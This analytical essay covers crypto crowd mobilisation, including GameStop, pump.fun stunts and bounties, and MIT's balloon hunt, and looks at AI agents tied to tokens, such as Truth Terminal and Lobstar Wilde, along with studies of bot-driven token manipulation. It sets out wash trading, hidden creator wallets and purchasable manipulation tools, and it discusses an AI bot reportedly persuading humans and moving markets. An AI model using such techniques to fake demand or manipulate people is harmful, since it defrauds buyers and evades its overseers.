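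The crowd that bought GameStop shares in January 2021 gathered much faster than Helium's or Axie's, but did little besides buy. Members of WallStreetBets, a forum on Reddit, urged one another to buy shares in the struggling chain of video game shops, partly to hurt hedge funds that had bet on the price falling. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the number of accounts trading the shares each day rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on January 27. The price rose from about $17 to a high of $483 on January 28, then fell below $60 within a week.

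Nobody directed the people who promoted GameStop shares. Keith Gill, the best-known advocate of the shares, posted his analysis and screenshots of his holdings but didn't hand out tasks. People wrote posts and made memes, and a few paid for billboards. In March 2021, forum members gave more than $350,000 to a gorilla charity in under a week, as a joke about their habit of calling themselves apes. The donations show that such a crowd can act on an idea unrelated to profit, though members again contributed money rather than work.

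GameStop had not organized the buying, but it got the most spendable money out of the episode by selling new shares for nearly $1.7 billion in total in April and June 2021. An issuer in this position doesn't need its buyers to do any work, because it can use their money to hire other people.

### Stunts and bounties

Memecoin promoters have had more success in getting people to perform stunts. A stunt takes a few minutes, needs no particular skill and can bring a token the attention it depends on. On pump.fun, the first performers were often the tokens' creators. The platform introduced livestreaming in late 2024. Within weeks, The Defiant reports, users were broadcasting threats of violence, animal abuse and self-harm to get people to buy. Pump.fun shut the feature down that November and relaunched it about five months later, but similar incidents had returned by September 2025. Nobody had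 to direct these people, because competing for the same viewers gave each of them a reason to go further than the last.

Disrupting women's basketball games in the summer of 2025 took more organization. An anonymous man told ESPN that his group had arranged for people to throw green sex toys onto the courts of the WNBA, the American professional league, to market a memecoin. Barnes (2025) checked parts of his story in *Crypto group says it orchestrated sex toy tosses in WNBA games*. The coin started trading on July 28, and the first throw came the next day, in Atlanta. Messages in the group's chat, which had over 1,000 members, showed that members knew about the throw before the game began.

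The man said the group had planned to throw toys in four arenas on August 5. In Phoenix, an 18-year-old hit two spectators with a toy, and police arrested him. In Brooklyn the toy didn't reach the court, and in Los Angeles one appeared to hit a player. In Seattle, the man said, the thrower backed out. The coin's price rose about 300% in a week. Some members also won money on a betting site by predicting when the next toy would land and what color it would be.

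It is uncertain how much of this the group directed. The man told ESPN that the Phoenix thrower was part of the plan, but CBS Sports' *Crypto group claims responsibility for WNBA 'sex toy' pranks* reports that the group denied ties to the arrests. According to police records, a man arrested in Atlanta confessed to the first throw, while the group's spokesman said it was someone else. The group had a coin to sell, which gave it good reason to claim credit for imitators. CBS Sports counted six known incidents. Even if the group was behind them all, they would have required well under 1% of its members to throw anything. But the throwers followed close direction, using the right object in the right arena on the right night, and they risked arrest. A promoter needs only a few such people for this kind of stunt, and a large crowd makes them easier to find.

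On June 4, 2026, pump.fun launched GO, a marketplace for stunts where anyone can offer a bounty in cryptocurrency. The company advertised it with the words "Pay ANYONE to do ANYTHING". By about June 21, GO had paid out more than $370,000, and some 270 open bounties offered over $200,000 more, an average of around $750 each, according to CoinMarketCap's *Pump fun's New Crypto Bounty Feature Under Fire* (2026), which summarizes a New York Post report. One man in the Philippines earned $15,000 for having "bounty fun" tattooed on his forehead.

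Brown (2026), in *The website where crypto promoters pay people to tattoo ads on themselves*, described a similar case for CNN. Ayush, a 21-year-old in Florida, had created a memecoin called bountywork and collected its trading fees. To get attention for it, he offered about $3,000 to anyone who would tattoo its name on their forehead. Many people sent AI-generated pictures of tattooed foreheads. On June 6, a man in Chennai, India, known as Arivu got the tattoo on camera. Protos' *Bounty-chasing Pump Fun users are tattooing crypto tickers on their faces* reports that the terms also required him to hold up a sheet of paper with Ayush's username on it.

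Ayush had misspelled the name in the task description, and Arivu had copied the misspelling. Ayush refused to pay because the tattoo would not promote his coin. Other people then created a coin named after the misspelling, supposedly to compensate Arivu. Ayush said this coin raised $30,000 for Arivu, but CNN could not establish whether Arivu received enough to make up for the lost bounty.

Arivu followed the instructions exactly, two days after the service opened and on the other side of the world from the person who wrote them. He didn't have to believe in the coin, own any of it or know why anybody wanted the tattoo. Speculation on the coin could help to pay the bounty through trading fees. The case also shows how little protection the worker has when an anonymous payer decides that the job isn't good enough.

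Other bounties were harmless or even kind. One person earned a little over $300 for being the first to prove they had gone to a McDonald's. Another accepted an offer of about $1,000 to bail someone out of jail and freed a 70-year-old homeless man in Nebraska, whose bail was $35. But Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that the first listings also included one offering about $690,000 for someone to film their own suicide, which was later gone from the site, and one offering nearly $25,000 to track down and film the family of a convicted killer. A listing doesn't show that the poster had the money or that anyone would have taken the job. Pump.fun's terms let the company reject any bounty or withhold the payment, so a dangerous bounty has to get past its moderators.

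The same company also pays users directly to promote tokens. They earn a daily sum based on how much trading their public recommendations attract. Software can measure that trading, so the scheme is closer to mining than to a stunt. *Pump Fun paid $700K to callers shilling mostly tiny tokens* (Lyon, 2026) reports that one user made almost $50,000. Of the 50 highest earners, 80% recommended tokens with an average market capitalization below $100,000. Critics complained that the scheme rewarded quantity over quality, and as with Helium's coverage, participants supplied a lot of what the formula paid for.

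### Paying an expert before asking for anything

*Crypto grifters are recruiting open-source AI developers* (Goedecke, 2026) describes how promoters reached two respected software engineers, Steve Yegge and Geoffrey Huntley. Yegge had built Gas Town, a system that runs many AI agents together on one task. Huntley had popularized the "Ralph Wiggum loop", which restarts an AI coding program whenever it stops. Both had released their ideas for anyone to use.

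A stranger created a token called $GAS with Bags, a launch service on Solana. Bags lets a token's creator assign a share of the trading fees to any Twitter account without asking the account's owner. As Goedecke reconstructs it, the creator or another trader then wrote to Yegge on LinkedIn about his "earnings" and described them as support for Gas Town. Yegge accepted the money, which had reached $238,000 when Goedecke wrote, and began posting about $GAS as a way to fund open-source software. Huntley promoted a similar token, $RALPH. If Yegge's share were 1% of the value traded, earning $238,000 would take about $24 million of trading.

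This approach works on people who would ignore an ordinary sales pitch, because the money is already there when the message arrives. Goedecke suggests that someone who heard about the plan beforehand might ask why supporters didn't just donate, or whether those supporters would lose their money. A few hundred thousand dollars makes these questions easier to forget, and it is a large sum for most open-source developers. Their followers also know enough about technology to buy a token. The developers know and trust one another, and Yegge wrote that he wouldn't have taken the offer seriously if Huntley hadn't already accepted one.

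But the promoters got endorsements, and no software. Gas Town and the Ralph loop existed before the tokens, and buying the tokens adds nothing to either. The fees depend on how much people trade, not on any particular task, so the developer earns more by posting about the token than by fixing a bug, and the income ends when the traders leave. Nothing in Goedecke's account suggests that the $238,000, which could pay for a year or more of programming, bought work the two men would not have done anyway. He expects most of the profit to go to insiders who bought early and sell to the developers' fans.

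An AI agent could carry out every step of this scheme, from creating the token to sending the message. It would then have a well-known engineer's attention and perhaps some goodwill. To get that engineer to build something specific, it would still have to offer to pay for the job, as anyone else would.

### Ten balloons in nine hours

A crowd can come together just as fast without a token. In late 2009, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $40,000 to the first team to find ten red weather balloons placed around the continental United States. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard and colleagues, 2011), the team's own paper, reports that the team started with four people and recruited almost 4,400 in the roughly 36 hours before the balloons went up. Rutherford and colleagues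 (2013) later put the figure at 4,400 within 48 hours.

The team set aside $4,000 of the prize for each balloon. The first person to report its location would get $2,000, the person who had invited them $1,000, that person's inviter $500, and so on, halving each time. Suppose Alice joins through the team's website and invites Bob, Bob invites Carol, and Carol invites Dave, who finds a balloon. The first column of figures shows what each person gets.

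| | Dave reports honestly | Dave invites a fake "Dave 2", who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dave | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Carol | $1,000 | $500 |
| Bob | $500 | $250 |
| Alice | $250 | $125 |
| Total | $3,750 | $3,875 |

However long the chain is, the payments for one balloon never add up to more than $4,000, so the team could not run out of money if it won. Dave would have received the same $2,000 if he had joined directly, so he had no reason to bypass Carol. Carol had a reason to invite people even if she never left her house. The best people to invite were far away, since they could find balloons she had no chance of seeing. Pickard and colleagues think this incentive may explain why recruits lived farther from their recruiters than a standard model of online friendship predicts.

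The 4,400 people formed 845 separate trees of invitations. The largest had 602 members and the deepest had 14 levels. On average, each person recruited 0.8 others, which reflects little more than the share of members who joined without an invitation, about a fifth. The average is below 1 in any finished count, because nobody has more than one recruiter and the person at the top of each tree has none. Pickard and colleagues nevertheless compare it with the tipping point of 1, above which a chain of invitations can keep growing.

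The rival teams' results make it harder to credit MIT's success to its rewards alone. A team from Georgia Tech promised the whole prize to the Red Cross and found nine balloons with 1,400 active members, helped by an early start and mass media coverage. George Hotz, a programmer with 35,000 Twitter followers, announced his entry and ended up with eight, four of them by trading information with other teams. Pickard and colleagues argue that altruism was not enough to mobilize people on a large scale, but MIT beat Georgia Tech by only one balloon. Their better evidence is that Twitter interest in Hotz's team peaked and faded quickly, while interest in MIT's team lasted until the end of the competition.

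MIT's recruits, like token holders, gained by bringing in others. But they earned nothing for recruiting unless someone further down their chain found a balloon, whereas a token holder profits whenever somebody else buys, even if nobody does anything useful. The whole effort cost at most $40,000, which DARPA would pay only to the winner. An AI agent with that much money to spend could make the same offer without creating a token, if it could convince people that it would pay.

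It would have to deal with the fraud in the table's last column, though. Dave invents a second identity and takes an extra $1,000, most of it from the people who recruited him. Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anyone had managed to do this. They suggest this was because the contest was too short for people to work out the trick, and because recruits had to give a social security number to collect their money. An agent that paid anonymous wallets would lack that identity check.

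## What have Truth Terminal and later AI agents achieved with tokens?

People ran MIT's balloon hunt, the stunts and the fee schemes. The first famous case with an AI at its center is Truth Terminal, a bot whose posts on X inspired a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, in October 2024. GOAT's market capitalization passed $1 billion the next month, and gifts of tokens made the bot a millionaire on paper. Humans took most of the important steps, though the popular version of the story is that an AI launched a coin and got rich from it.

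### Where the bot came from

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talking to each other and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. He had only prompted Claude, partly with text that other copies of Claude had written, though some accounts wrongly say he had fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples). The conversations drifted into mysticism and crude jokes, and some described a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a paper about this religion with help from another copy of Claude.

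He did fine-tune the model behind Truth Terminal. He started from Llama 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, and trained it on his paper and about 500 of the conversations. The bot's later repeated references to goatse therefore came from material he had chosen. On June 17, 2024, he connected it to an X account, where it could post by typing a command.

In July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen talked to the bot on X and offered it a grant. Ettinger reports in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...* that the bot replied with a wish list. The list included a better processor, $10,000–15,000 for further training, $20,000–30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000.

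The bot also pitched Andreessen a token that people could buy only if they had interacted with it enough. According to Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, this vague hint of a future token was enough to start users "farming" interactions with the bot, presumably in the hope of qualifying. Their interest slowly faded until GOAT appeared.

### The night of October 10

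Truth Terminal had been posting about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the bot on "writing about it until I manifest it into existence". An anonymous pump.fun user then created a token with that name, and the bot endorsed it a few hours later.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 10, 10:11 p.m. | Truth Terminal | Posted about Goatseus Maximus |
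| October 10, 11:17 p.m. | A cryptocurrency enthusiast on X | Pointed out the new token and linked it to the bot |
| October 11, 1:16 a.m. | Ayrey | Asked the bot whether it endorsed the token |
| October 11, 1:28 a.m. | Truth Terminal | Endorsed the token |

Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT as "a funny meme that has people excited". Squiffs reports that people who had already bought the token were coaxing the bot to talk about it, and that the token's market capitalization rose from $4,000 to $19 million. It passed $500 million in little more than a week. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* put it above $800 million less than two weeks after the launch.

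The bot owned just under 0.2% of the GOAT supply, worth about $1.6 million at Blockworks' valuation. Traders had persuaded it to share a wallet address and sent it nearly two million of the billion tokens pump.fun had created. Ordinary buyers and whoever had bought first held the rest.

### How much did Ayrey control?

Humans controlled Truth Terminal's wallets. Blockworks noted in October 2024 that the bot could not yet sign transactions, so it couldn't buy or sell anything. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the bitcoin wallet had moved most of Andreessen's money through a series of other wallets. An unsigned article, All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, says that Ayrey could withdraw the grant only with a council's approval. Even if that is right, people still controlled the grant, though several had to agree instead of one.

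It is less clear how much Ayrey controlled the posts. He had the login for the X account, but said that he didn't post to it himself and had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse image. He also said he was monitoring the bot in real time to reinforce its learning. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described a more active role, saying "I select branches". The model generates several continuations of a text, and he picks the interesting ones and generates more from there. He didn't say how many of the public posts he had chosen this way.

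Choosing from even a few drafts can make an endorsement much more likely. Suppose the model would endorse GOAT in one out of ten replies when asked about it. Someone choosing among eight drafts would then find at least one endorsement 57% of the time. To judge how readily the model endorsed GOAT on October 11, we would need to know whether Ayrey saw any other drafts and what they contained.

The traders also steered the bot, since it read the messages people sent it. After some users raised concerns, Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he looked at promoted a coin. If so, he could no longer have kept the bot off the subject by choosing among its drafts.

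Some of the credit Truth Terminal got was wrong. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* reports that the bot neither created a website for GOAT nor helped register the domain name, although Ayrey said it had done both.

### Manipulator or mascot?

Some people concluded that an AI had learned to manipulate a market, and its posts did move prices. GOAT jumped when the bot posted about it, and a token called Russell rose 30% within hours of a brief endorsement on October 21. Ayrey encouraged a version of this reading. In a post quoted by IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of cryptocurrency, he described a "misaligned language model" persuading a human to give it an X account and build tools for it. He told CIP that its humor had persuaded him to act on its behalf. By this account, Ayrey was the first person the bot recruited, and he did far more for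 it than any buyer of GOAT. But he had trained it on the ideas he then found compelling, and he had an interest in making his art project sound powerful.

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* instead treats the bot as a character Ayrey managed. In this reading, Andreessen knew he was giving money to a person, and both men played up the idea of an independent AI because it made a good story. Traders then used the bot as a mascot for a coin that neither it nor Ayrey had created.

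The events of October 10 and 11 better fit the reading of Truth Terminal as a mascot. A stranger made the token, traders asked for publicity, and Ayrey asked the question that led the bot to endorse it. The bot probably couldn't see its wallet balance, since Ayrey talked about adding that feature the following weekend. It had mentioned wanting to launch a token, but nothing it did that night required a plan for making money.

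Still, the model did more than a mascot usually does. It wrote the posts that gave the token its name, and those posts had attracted many of the account's 63,400 followers. *Existential Conversations* calls the episode an illustration of "hyperstition", an idea that becomes real because people act on it. Much of the appeal probably came from the mostly false belief that an AI was acting alone. A human posting the same jokes would have been much less of a novelty, and later agents can't count on being novel either.

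A second token, SCOOP, was closer to a case of people following an AI's instructions. Fans searched the old Claude conversations and found a passage in which a character called Tim wanted to launch a token, keep half the supply and make a film about goatse. Somebody created the token and sent the requested share to Truth Terminal's wallet. Blockworks reports that the share was worth over $7 million on paper at first and $4.4 million later the same day. Nobody had asked the creator to do this, but launching a token is quick and cheap, and the creator could hope to profit. Making the film would have been a better test of what the bot's fans were willing to do.

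### What the money bought

Other promoters soon noticed that people were watching the bot's wallet, so they sent it their own tokens as free advertising. By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million on paper. CryptoRank observed that selling them would more or less kill the projects behind them.

Ayrey and the humans on the bot's finance committee managed to sell some of its Fartcoin, a memecoin that had become one of its more valuable holdings. They accepted an anonymous buyer's private offer to avoid disrupting the market, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). The proceeds went into buying more GOAT, another memecoin, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*.

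The bot also got its own organization. IQ.wiki says the bot's tokens were legally Ayrey's personal property, which created tax and legal problems for him. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to hold the wallets and intellectual property. ChainCatcher describes the foundation as a short-term arrangement, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal autonomous. CoinGape reports that Ayrey had also assembled a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates. These people work for the bot in some sense, but Ayrey recruited them and decided their role.

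GOAT meanwhile lost most of its value. Yu, Zhao and Sui studied the tokens of 11 AI projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal's, in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026). The tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, and each fell by at least 88%. A fall of 88–99% from a peak of $1 billion would leave between $10 million and $120 million. Of the nearly 288,000 wallets that had held GOAT, 54% lost money and 36% made a profit. The median loss was one cent, which suggests that many of these wallets only ever held trivial amounts.

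### The boom in agent tokens

Two pieces of software helped others copy the idea. ElizaOS, a free toolkit for building agents, became popular in October 2024 through a project called ai16z, whose name plays on that of Andreessen's firm, a16z. When an ElizaOS agent receives a message, the software first adds information such as wallet balances and prices to the prompt. The language model then chooses an action, which can include a trade if the developer has installed a plugin for it. Finally, the software updates the agent's memory.

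The other was Virtuals, a platform that gives each new agent a wallet and a token. The token starts on a bonding curve, much as on pump.fun. But buyers have to pay in the platform's own token, VIRTUAL, so each popular agent also creates demand for it. By September 2025, people had launched over 17,000 agents there.

Estimates of the boom's size depend on what they count. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a valuation of $8.6 billion for blockchain-based AI agents in December 2024. *Eliza* (2025), a paper from the ElizaOS project, gives more than $20 billion for 1 January 2025. That figure is the combined value of selected projects that had built agents with ElizaOS, so a large project with one small agent would add its whole value to the total.

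Yu and colleagues compared the peak market capitalization of several agents' tokens with the peak value of the treasuries the agents were supposed to manage.

| Agent | Built with | Peak market capitalization | Peak treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | ElizaOS | $2.7 billion | $23 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | ElizaOS | $275 million | $172,000 |
| Vader AI | Virtuals | $143 million | $27,000 |
| Axelrod | Virtuals | $23 million | $2,200 |

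The teams may have had other money, such as fees or proceeds from selling their own tokens. But buyers had valued Axelrod, which was meant to trade for its holders, at about 10,000 times the most money it ever had to trade with. In November 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts trading tips, had 421,080 token holders and a treasury of $3,393. By then, ai16z's treasury had fallen to $139,000.

Most of these agents also did little by themselves. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects and found that only three traded with pooled funds. Even where the researchers could see every transaction, they couldn't tell whether software or a person had started each one. The ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said that few agents on its platform were capable of advanced trading. The study's survey of agents ends in November 2025, so it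 is weak evidence of what agents built on newer models can do.

The Virtuals team also thought that agents did better when their founders gave their real names and knew about trading. This would be a problem for an AI trying to raise money without a human partner, because it would have to either admit that it had no human founder or invent one.

Token prices peaked around January 2025 and then collapsed together. By the end of February 2026, holders of the 11 Solana tokens had lost about $192 million between them. This total is less reliable than it looks, because about $166 million of it comes from Aiccelerate DAO alone, including nearly $57 million from a single wallet. The method also treats any transfer into a wallet as a purchase, so it can count moving tokens between two wallets as a trade. The distribution of results is more informative than the total, with about 62% of wallets losing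 money and 2,590 wallets making $1.8 billion, or 81% of all the gains. Among AI tokens more broadly, *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found 1,837 listed, of which 545 were not trading at its cutoff date.

The boom did leave some software behind. Developers built more than 90 plugins for ElizaOS, and outsiders contributed trading tools to Virtuals. Rising token prices may have attracted some of these contributors, as they attracted people to Helium. But human teams ran the projects, and although the developers were building tools for agents, no agent had assigned them the work.

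### Token talk on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site modeled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. Many of them run on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to its owner's computer. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 106,136 English posts from roughly the first five days by subject. About 18% dealt with tokens, trading and other ways of making money, compared with 31% on consciousness and identity. In a community called "clawnch", 71% of posts dealt with ways of making money.

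Agents wrote about minting tokens, paying their own server bills and hiring one another for tasks such as collecting data. Li and colleagues describe this as an autonomous economy, but they analyzed posts and comments, not payments. An agent can write that it has launched a token or hired a helper without having done so. Half of the posts on the site got two comments or fewer, and agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them. This doesn't look like agents persuading one another to invest together, though they could have coordinated by watching prices.

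It is also unclear how many of the posts were the agents' own idea. The rule against human posting doesn't stop an owner from telling an agent what to write, and people with a token to sell have a financial reason to do so. One post asked for upvotes so that the agent's owner could find a girlfriend, and proposed to pay for the search with fees from a token called $CUPIDO. This could just as easily be the owner's joke as the agent's own proposal. Li and colleagues don't report whether the token earned anything.

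In *Into the mist*, Jack Clark of Anthropic noted cryptocurrency scams among the site's big posts on February 1, but he was more interested in where the site might lead. He asked what would happen once agents started offering bounties to humans. An agent would need money to do that, and the next case shows how easily an agent can gain and lose it.

### The agent that gave its tokens away

On February 20, 2026, Nik Pash, a programmer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL. Its task was to turn the money into $1 million. ForkLog reports that strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, after the agent, and assigned the trading fees to the agent's wallet. They also gave the agent 5% of the supply. Promoters had earlier used the same approach on a person, Steve Yegge.

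An X user called "treasure David" soon told the agent that a lobster had given his uncle tetanus and that he needed 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars, for the treatment. The agent sent him all 52.4 million of its LOBSTAR tokens. According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, Pash said that a crash had wiped the agent's memory of its balance and that the agent then mistook its whole holding for tokens it had just bought.

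Reports give very different values for the gift because they measure different things. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* values the tokens at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and over $420,000 after the price rose. The recipient sold them for only about $40,000, 16% of their paper value at the transfer. If he sold everything at once into one simple pool, it would have held about 10 million tokens and $48,000 before the sale. The agent would have received no more by selling the same way.

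Lobstar Wilde could send tokens without a human's signature, which Truth Terminal could not do in October 2024. It also received a potential $40,000 without designing a token or finding a buyer. A newer model with more reliable records might have kept the money and used it to hire people. But strangers had found out that the agent would pay people who told it a sad story. An agent trying to fund anything over several months would have to turn down thousands of such requests, some much cleverer than this one.

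## How much of a token's demand comes from bots, and do they draw in real buyers?

Truth Terminal attracted buyers partly because they believed an AI was acting alone. Most software in token markets is instead designed to look like a crowd of ordinary people. Social bots are social media accounts run partly or wholly by software, and they can post, comment and follow other accounts. Trading bots are used to buy a new token before anyone else or to make it look heavily traded. Most of these programs are far simpler than an AI agent. If they can already set off a rush of buyers, an agent could raise money without being especially persuasive.

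Most studies count the accounts or tokens that show signs of bots, rather than measuring how much of the buying bots do. The two measures can differ widely because bots can produce nearly all of a token's volume without adding lasting demand. They can do this through wash trading, which means trading with oneself to make demand look real. Suppose a creator on pump.fun buys 1 SOL's worth of their own token and sells it again, 50 times over. The token now has 100 SOL of trading volume, or about $10,000, but nobody holds any more of it than before. The fees come to 1.25 SOL, and the creator gets 0.30 SOL of that back, so the trades cost about $95.

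### Accounts that pose as fans

Nizzoli and colleagues (2020), in *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation*, collected three months of messages from Twitter, Telegram and Discord. Of the Twitter accounts that spread invitations to cryptocurrency channels on the other two services, they judged 56.3% deceptive, either because a detection program classed them as bots or because Twitter had suspended them. About 93% of the bots' invitations led to Telegram channels that organized pump and dumps. Sending invitations is easy to automate, so the share of bots among cryptocurrency users in general was probably much lower. Neither figure measures how many people accepted the invitations.

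In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts (*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*). They named it "fox8" after one of the websites it promoted. The accounts used stolen photographs, posted about cryptocurrency, and replied to and retweeted one another. Some gave themselves away by posting ChatGPT's refusals, which began with phrases like "as an AI language model". Software for detecting machine-written text could not reliably tell the accounts from human ones. A more careful operator would have filtered out the refusals, so the researchers may have caught only a clumsy example. They studied how the accounts behaved, so their results don't show whether anyone bought anything because of them.

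In 2023, the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group that studies online manipulation, analyzed about three million tweets about 18 tokens listed on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. It reported that activity by bot-like accounts came before price rises for some of the tokens. News coverage presented this as evidence that bots had driven up the prices, but the timing alone can't establish that.

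### When the posts come first

A token's price can rise after bots post about it without the posts having drawn in any buyers. When an exchange announces that it will list a token, programs that watch for such news might post about it within seconds, while people take an hour to read it and buy. In that case, the price would have risen just as far without the posts. Bot operators also have a reason to choose tokens that are already becoming popular, because more people will see their posts. And whoever pays for the posts has probably bought the token as well, so part of the rise may come from the promoter's own money.

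To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare tokens that bots traded with similar tokens that they didn't. In the September 2026 data on pump.fun, tokens that attracted known groups of early-buying wallets tended to rise and fall more sharply than others, as in a pump and dump. When Gafarov compared them only with tokens that had looked similar at the start, the difference disappeared. The groups may just be good at spotting tokens that were going to move anyway.

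*Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) tried to estimate how much persistent rings of wallets increase buying in a token's first hour, using data on 166,098 launches. Kamat withdrew all the numerical results in October after discovering that the purchase records included sales and missed many real purchases. Research on messaging apps has made more progress in detecting suspicious activity than in establishing what causes it. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) identifies when unusual bursts of attention on Telegram coincide with trading that looks like a pump and dump. This could help an exchange decide which tokens to investigate, but a burst of messages can follow a price rise as well as trigger one.

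### How many tokens have trading bots?

*Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, by Ding, Luo and Xu, provides the most detailed count. It covers 6,000 pump.fun tokens, half launched before the TRUMP memecoin appeared in January 2025 and half after. The sample includes both failed and successful tokens, and the researchers weighted it to represent all launches.

| What Ding and colleagues looked for | What they took it to mean | Share of tokens |
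|---|---|---|
| A purchase within about two seconds after launch | Sniper bot | 84% |
| At least one comment that reads like a bot's | Comment bot | 26% |
| Another wallet buying in the same block as the launch | Creator buying through hidden wallets | 24% |
| A wallet that repeatedly buys and sells equal amounts | Wash-trading bot | 4% |

(A block is a batch of transactions recorded together, about every 0.4 seconds on Solana.) Excluding bots, Ding and colleagues found that the median token had only nine traders. So bots are present at most launches, and they may make up a large part of the early demand at an ordinary one. But a token with one small bot purchase counts the same in these percentages as one that bots dominate.

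The figure for hidden wallets is the least certain. Ding and colleagues assume that only the creator can arrange a purchase in the launch block, because Solana has no public waiting area where others could see a launch in advance. Pine Analytics, in *Exit Liquidity Machines*, found same-block purchases in more than half of pump.fun tokens. The firm could trace money from creators to early buyers in far fewer launches, just over 15,000 according to BeInCrypto. That is probably an undercount, since creators can hide the link by sending the money indirectly.

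Gafarov followed those longer routes over 88 hours and found about 100,600 cases in which one source funded at least three wallets, typically four, that then bought the same token. All but 8% of the wallets appeared in more than one case. Some of the sources may be services with many customers, so these cases aren't necessarily all one person pretending to be several. Still, five wallets that look to a newcomer like separate early buyers may belong to the same person.

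Gafarov describes a large study by Szwajcok and colleagues, *Meme Coin Factories* (2026), that documents a market for software to manipulate pump.fun tokens. It sorts the manipulation into wash trading, hiding the creator's address, coordinated selling, copycat coins and manipulation of social media. A person who wants to fake a crowd of buyers can therefore buy the tools, and an AI agent with a wallet could do the same instead of building its own.

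### Faked growth among the winners

For *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) collected data on 34,988 memecoins in October 2024, most of them on four blockchains, and followed their prices for three months. Among those with usable data, 707 more than doubled in price, and the researchers found signs of artificial growth in 82.6% of these. In a later version of the study, the share is 82.89%, or 586 tokens.

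This finding covers 707 tokens, though it is often misread as covering all 34,988 memecoins. The signs of manipulation also differ in strength. The study's introduction counts concentrated ownership as one, and in 359 of the 707 tokens the ten largest holders owned more than 30% of the supply. Such concentration makes manipulation easier but doesn't prove that any took place.

The evidence of wash trading is more direct. Mongardini and Mei found 377 tokens that had at least one day when trading volume rose by more than 500% while the price moved by less than 5%. In 271 of these tokens, at least one trader had bought and sold almost exactly the same amount on such a day. By this stricter test alone, about 38% of the high-return tokens had wash trading.

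The other technique they describe is to buy a small amount from a nearly empty liquidity pool, which raises the price steeply. LAPTOP's first minutes showed how little money this can take. In the full collection, 47 tokens had a nominal market capitalization above $1 billion, and more than half of those had less than $1,000 in their pools. A price jump shows that somebody bought the token, but the buyer may be the issuer and the amount may be tiny.

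A high share of the winners showed signs of manipulation, but to tell whether manipulation made them win, we would need to know how often similar tokens that failed showed the same signs. If 80% of the failures did too, faking growth would be common practice and give little advantage. Some of the high returns also come almost entirely from the manipulation itself, since a purchase can double the price in a nearly empty pool without attracting any outside buyers.

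### The minute a bot appears

Ding and colleagues tried to better isolate the bots' effect by tracking the number of traders minute by minute. If a token's first wash-trading bot appeared 40 minutes after launch, for example, they compared the change in its number of traders with the change in tokens that never had such a bot, measuring both from 10 to 70 minutes after launch. They combined the results for every token that acquired a bot, and did the same separately for comment bots.

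After a wash-trading bot appeared, a token had about 98% more traders than expected from the comparison tokens. For comment bots, the increase was about 116%. Ding and colleagues conclude that both kinds of bot strongly attract inexperienced traders.

Wash trading may bring people in because, at the time of the study, every trade on pump.fun moved the token to the front page, so even a fake trade advertised it. Traders saw comments only after clicking on the token, so it is odd that comment bots seem to bring in more people than wash trading does.

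One likely reason is that crowds attract comments. Ding and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether each comment came from a bot, and counted a token as having a bot comment if the model flagged even one. The model looked for short, excited slogans with no context, but many human memecoin traders write that way too. When a token suddenly becomes popular, people leave more comments, so at least one is more likely to be flagged. That comment would then appear to have drawn a crowd that had already begun to gather.

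The comparison tokens make this problem worse. The median token in the sample reached its highest price about ten seconds after launch, so most tokens that never had a comment bot were probably dead long before the 40-minute mark. A token that gets its first bot comment at that point is one of the few survivors, and survivors may gain traders for many other reasons. Promoters can also buy comment bots, wash-trading bots and hidden wallets from the same seller. If they use several at once, part of the effect attributed to comments could come from the fake trades.

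Creators' profits suggest a much smaller role for comment bots. Creators earned an average of $132 from tokens without comment bots and $5.74 more from tokens with them. At that rate, it would take the extra profit from about 174 tokens to pay for one $1,000 bounty. Average profit was $124 without wash trading and $556 with it, before the cost of running the bots. These comparisons are between different tokens, so even the larger gain may partly reflect promoters using their bots on the most promising ones. But if comment bots do double the number of traders, the added traders bring the creator very little money.

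### Outsiders or other bots?

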